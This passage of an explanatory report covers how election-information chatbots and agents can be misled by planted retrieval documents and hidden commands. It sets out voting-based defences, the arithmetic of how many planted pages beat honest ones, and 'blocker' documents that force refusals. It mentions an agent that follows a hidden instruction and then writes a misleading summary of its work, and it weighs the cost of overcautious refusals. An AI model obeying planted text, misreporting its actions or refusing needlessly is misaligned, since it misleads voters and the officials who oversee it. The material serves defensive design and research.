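| 1 | At least 3 of 4 | 94.8% |
| 2 | All 3 | 72.9% |
| 3 | Impossible, since only 2 are left | 0% |

With two planted passages, the attacker still usually fails in the remaining 27.1 percent of cases. The false date has two votes and needs a third, so one of the genuine passages would have to produce the same false date by mistake. Otherwise no date has a majority, and the chatbot can say that it cannot confirm the deadline and link to the official page. With three planted passages, the false date has a majority, and the chatbot gives it with apparent support from several sources.

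The 99.1 percent figure assumes that the passages are independent. If all five copy the same outdated state page, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 90 percent of the time. This could explain a failure like the one in Arizona, in which five companies' models gave the same superseded deadline for fixing a ballot signature.

Real answers are also harder to count than votes, because "October 27" and "a week before the election" can mean the same date. Xiang and colleagues' software extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again. An attacker who repeats "November 2" a hundred times on one page still adds only one to that date's count.

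The researchers could also prove for some questions that no planted passage, whatever it contained, would change the outcome. For a simple vote, the proof compares the leading answer with the runner-up among the honest passages that remain after the attacker's pages have pushed others out:

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

If six honest passages support October 27 and three support October 29, one planted passage for October 29 cannot close the gap, but it can produce a tie if the count is five to four.

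On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly when nobody attacked it. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38 percent of the questions. The rest of the questions it had answered correctly had no guarantee, though it might still answer many of them correctly under attack. The evaluation focused mainly on attacks that planted one passage among ten. An ordinary system scored 69 percent without an attack and had no guarantee for any question. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

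### Keeping the largest group that agrees

Reducing an answer to keywords loses information, especially from long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another and gives only that set to the model for the final answer. If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

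In one test, the researchers placed a hidden command in the first or tenth of ten retrieved documents. The table shows the share of Natural Questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly.

| Method | No attack | Command in first document | Command in tenth document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

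ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well as the ordinary system when there was no attack, which matters because most voters' questions will not involve one. Under attack, its advantage was even greater on longer answers. When the model wrote biographies, a command in the tenth document reduced the ordinary system's quality score from 81 to 9.8 out of 100, while ReliabilityRAG's fell only from 80.1 to 79.

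The method assumes that an attacker will find it hard to reach the top of the ranking. Search companies have fought manipulation for decades, so the assumption is reasonable for a popular question. It is less reasonable for Alder County, where the planted pages matched the question better than the county's own notice. If the model reads each of the county's five passages separately and works out October 27 from the state rule, the two methods give different results.

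| Planted pages | Answers from the five passages | Strict majority | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 27 twice; November 2, October 29 and October 23 once each | No majority, so a link | October 27 |
| 2 | October 27 twice; November 2 twice; October 29 once | No majority, so a link | November 2, because the planted pages rank higher |
| 3 | November 2 three times; October 27 twice | November 2 | November 2 |

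Requiring a strict majority leads to more refusals, but with two planted pages it avoids an error that could make a resident lose their vote. The county could also break the tie by ranking official pages first, since Shen and colleagues' method accepts reliability scores in place of search rank. Removing the outdated 2024 page and the irrelevant article about a neighbouring state would also help, because they take up places that correct passages could fill.

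Newer methods still depend on honest passages being in the majority, sometimes a large one. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns combinations of retrieved texts into lists of numbers and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations. When 20 percent of the retrieved texts were planted, the system answered 71 percent of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1 percent. But its guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are free of planted text. Ten texts form 45 pairs. If two texts are planted, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 are, so the guarantee fails even though seven of the ten texts are honest. *RAGSentinel* (August 2026) also relies on an honest majority, because it starts by estimating the "benign majority consensus direction".

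### Why a majority fails in a data void

A vote can only produce the right answer if enough honest passages contain it. Xiang and colleagues state that if useful honest passages do not outnumber malicious ones, even a person could not work out the answer from the passages alone. On the morning after the Talarico accusation, a search could find copies of the claim but probably no denial. Answering from each copy separately and then taking a vote would have produced a unanimous result in favour of the false story.

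An attacker needs only h + 1 pages to outvote h honest ones. If a county commissioner has two honest articles written about her, the attacker needs three pages. The network of supposed local news outlets found in October had five or six sites in most of the states it covered, enough to outvote four or five honest articles if each site contributed one passage.

Some defences compare retrieved text with what the model learned in training. Tan and colleagues point out that these defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the subject. Models usually know little about local races, and their training can't cover a rumour that started yesterday.

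A chatbot needs a minimum amount of evidence for a claim, as well as agreement from a majority of sources. For a claim that could damage a candidate, a reasonable minimum is two publishers with known owners and separate reporting. Five sites that cite one another would not meet it, and neither would two newspapers that reprinted the same agency story. A voting deadline, however, has an official source, so one current notice from the county should outweigh any number of other pages. If the chatbot cannot find that notice, it should give the county election office's link and phone number instead of a date.

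### Limiting what an agent can do

Because no model reliably separates instructions from data, the software around it has to do so. In Alder County, a model with no tools could read incoming letters and output only a form containing a voter number and fixed choices, such as "asks for a mail ballot" or "reports a change of address". Ordinary software would check the form and pass it to the agent that can look up records. Gudiño-Rosero's pipeline for public opinions uses a similar step. A hidden command could still make the first model choose the wrong option, but the command itself would not reach the agent. The protection weakens if the form has a free-text box, because the first model could copy the command into it.

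Least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires, limits the damage when this separation fails. The agent that handles ballot requests can look up one voter at a time but cannot export the register. It can draft a reply to the address on file but not to one that appears only in the letter. Its access ends when the task is finished. These limits apply whether or not anyone has manipulated the agent.

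The agent should use only skills that the office has read and copied to its own storage. The office records a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, and the software blocks any version with a different code. An automatic scan is a useful extra check, although most of its alarms may be false. Locking the version gives little protection if the skill makes the agent fetch further instructions from a website, so the office also has to block that connection.

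Human approval works only if the person sees what will change. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction may also write a misleading summary of its work. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should therefore produce the approval screen from the change itself, showing the old entry next to the new one, such as "October 27" beside "November 2". The more routine approvals a clerk has to give, the less carefully she will read them, so offices can let the agent carry out reversible steps, such as sorting mail, without asking.

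CivAI suggests that offices with especially sensitive information arrange for the AI provider to keep none of it. This protects voters' privacy, but it removes a record that investigators would need after an attack, so the office has to keep its own log of each question, the passages retrieved, the answer, every action and every approval. The office should store the log where the agent cannot edit it and keep it for several months, because reports of an incident can arrive late. Since the log will contain private details, only a few people should be able to open it.

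### Practising a correction

Some false answers will get through, and the office will then have hours to correct them. An office can rehearse in September by putting a harmless false entry into a test copy of its assistant and timing how long staff take to remove every trace of it. The procedure might be:

1. Confirm the true fact with the official responsible and write down the time.
2. Switch the assistant to a prepared link for that subject, while leaving other answers available.
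3. Save a copy of the false document, then remove it from the knowledge base and from the agent's memory.
4. Search the log for every answer that used the document, and contact the residents who can be identified.
5. Publish a dated notice that names the rumour and denies it.
6. Tell the state, neighbouring counties, Democracy Works and the AI companies.
7. Ask the original question again in several wordings and languages until the answers are right.

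No published trial has measured how much such a drill helps. But the notice in the fifth step is worth preparing, because in the Talarico case the AI tools' answers improved once fact-checks were available.

Small rumours may need a correction most. CivAI gives the example of a fake post, made to look as if it came from a real Virginia news outlet, that tells voters they will have to pay for parking at the polls. In a small town, such a claim is hard to check and might seem too minor for officials to deny. If they don't deny it, a chatbot would find the claim but no correction.

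Officials will also need a way to prove that a notice is theirs, because language models make it easy to copy an official website. The Brennan Center notes that many of the nearly 10,000 local election officials have no support staff or public information officer to help them rebut false information quickly. A state could publish a signed list of its counties' web addresses, which chatbots could use to tell the real sites from copies.

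### What ElectionBot tested

An office can also publish a refutation before most people have heard the rumour, which psychologists call prebunking. Caltech's ElectionBot study tested this during the 2024 presidential election (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). The researchers recruited 5,432 registered voters between October 24 and November 4 and reached 4,385 of them again the week after the election.

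The rumours concerned either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article that GPT-4o had written. For the treatment group, the chat or article refuted rumours about the assigned subject. The control group got neutral material on voting plans and the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

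The chatbot's design would suit an official assistant. One model checked each message for frustration, irrelevance or attempts to take control of the chatbot. Another tracked the conversation and determined when to move to the next scripted question. A third wrote the reply using the prepared article and facts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, though it could also draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge.

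| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assigned rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with rumours on the other subject | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08, not distinguishable from zero |

The effects of prebunking are small but useful. After reading the articles that promoted the rumours, the control group moved about 0.19 points towards believing them, while the treatment group moved about 0.13 points away. Prebunking also reduced belief in rumours it had not mentioned. That effect looks larger than the effect on the assigned rumours, but the margins of error overlap.

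Confidence in the election rose only briefly, probably because the result changed people's views far more. Republicans became much more confident after their candidate won. The treatment did not significantly change anyone's confidence that their own ballot or their county's ballots would be counted correctly.

Linegar and colleagues expected the chatbot to work better than the article, but the two were about equally effective against belief in rumours. The article group had only 624 people, too few to detect a small difference. The result is useful to an office with one employee, because a page is cheaper than a chatbot and does not need protection against manipulation during a conversation. A page can also fill a data void, because other companies' chatbots can retrieve it.

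The experiment measured what people believed, not whether the chatbot gave correct deadlines or resisted planted documents, so it is not evidence that an official chatbot would be safe. It also tested only text in English.

### When refusing does more harm than answering

Critics of cautious chatbots argue that a refusal sends voters to worse sources. Erikson makes a version of this argument against the Brazilian electoral court's March 2026 ban on chatbots giving voting advice. A chatbot can explain an election to people at their own level of knowledge, while conventional voting-advice tools mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. NPR's August experiment partly supports the concern, because lists of links failed to challenge foreign propaganda more often than chatbots did.

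Whether a refusal helps depends on what people do next. Suppose a share c of voters open the official link and get the right answer there, and the others look elsewhere and are misled with probability e. A refusal then misleads fewer people than an answer if

chance that the answer is wrong > (1 − c) × e

Suppose a chatbot gives people a link instead of an answer. If 60 percent open the link and a quarter of the others find a wrong answer elsewhere, 10 percent are misinformed, so the chatbot should answer only when its own chance of error is below 10 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a single policy for all questions is a mistake. A chatbot with a current official entry is probably wrong far less than 10 percent of the time and should answer. One that has found only a month-old blog may well be above the threshold. The calculation leaves out people who give up after a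 refusal and miss a deadline, which is a reason to make the link lead straight to the right page.

Attackers can also cause refusals. Tan and colleagues describe an attack in which one planted "blocker" document makes a system decline to answer a particular question. This would be easy if the system refused whenever its sources disagreed. Approved entries should therefore take precedence, so that a stranger's page can't change or suppress the county's answer.

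### Relying on one supplier

ChatGPT's election data and Claude's voting banner both depend on Democracy Works. If Democracy Works published a wrong deadline, or an attacker got into its systems, false information could reach millions of people at once. But a single correction can also reach all of them.

A second source reduces the risk if it is independent of the first. A chatbot could compare the supplied date with the one on the state's own page and withhold it if the two disagree. If each source independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, both would be wrong about one time in 10,000. In practice, they would fail together more often, because both may get their facts from the same county office. Suppliers can guard against that by phoning the office before accepting an unusual change, such as an extension in the last week.

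### Who counts as authoritative

OpenAI says that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results", which is the right starting point for practical questions. But deferring to officials does not settle every dispute, because politicians also argue about who may set those rules. In April 2026, for example, a group of senators that included 39 Democrats introduced a bill to repeal an executive order on federal elections, according to LegiScan's *US SB4369*.

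A chatbot can report which rule officials are applying without deciding whether the rule is lawful. If a court might change a deadline, the answer should give the current deadline, say that a case is pending and name the office that will announce any change. This approach also separates the roles of different authorities. A county can say where a polling place is, a state agency can explain eligibility, and a court can suspend a rule.

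No source is an authority on which candidate has the better housing policy, and treating the government as one would be dangerous. Waight and colleagues' study of Chinese state media shows that material from a government can make a model's answers more favourable to it. A list of approved sources should therefore cover only dates, places and procedures. For political questions, a chatbot should name the people making each claim and let the user compare them. Publishing the list would let parties object before the election, and an outside auditor could check whether the company had applied it evenly.

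### Legal duties in force and pending

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The category excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for planning campaign logistics. High-risk systems must keep logs, allow human oversight and be protected against data poisoning, among other requirements.

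These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as National Law Review reported that month. The new date for the election category is December 2, 2027. Even then, an assistant that only gives deadlines probably falls outside the category, because its provider does not intend to influence anyone's vote. A chatbot built to recommend parties is more likely to be covered. An attacker who manipulates an ordinary assistant does not change its provider's intention, so the category misses much of the risk to voters.

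According to Erikson, other European rules already require online platforms to disclose how political advertisements target users, and the Digital Services Act has a system of independent audits. Erikson proposes similar audits for chatbots' voting advice. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits of AI models.

A narrower proposal in the U.S. Senate, the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025), would give the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election officials, 60 days to publish guidelines on AI for election offices. The guidelines would cover the uses and risks of AI in running elections, cybersecurity, and how offices should respond when AI systems affect the spread of accurate information or disinformation. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Susan Collins and Mark Kelly introduced the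 bill in July 2025, and OpenAI supports it.

An earlier version passed the Senate Rules Committee in May 2024, according to NACo's *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation ahead of 2024 General Elections*. The current bill was still in that committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. Congress would have had to enact it by September 3 to guarantee guidelines before the midterms. The bill would also require a study of how AI affected the 2024 elections, due by July 31, 2026. The guidelines would be voluntary for election offices, and the bill would not require AI companies to change how their chatbots answer voters.
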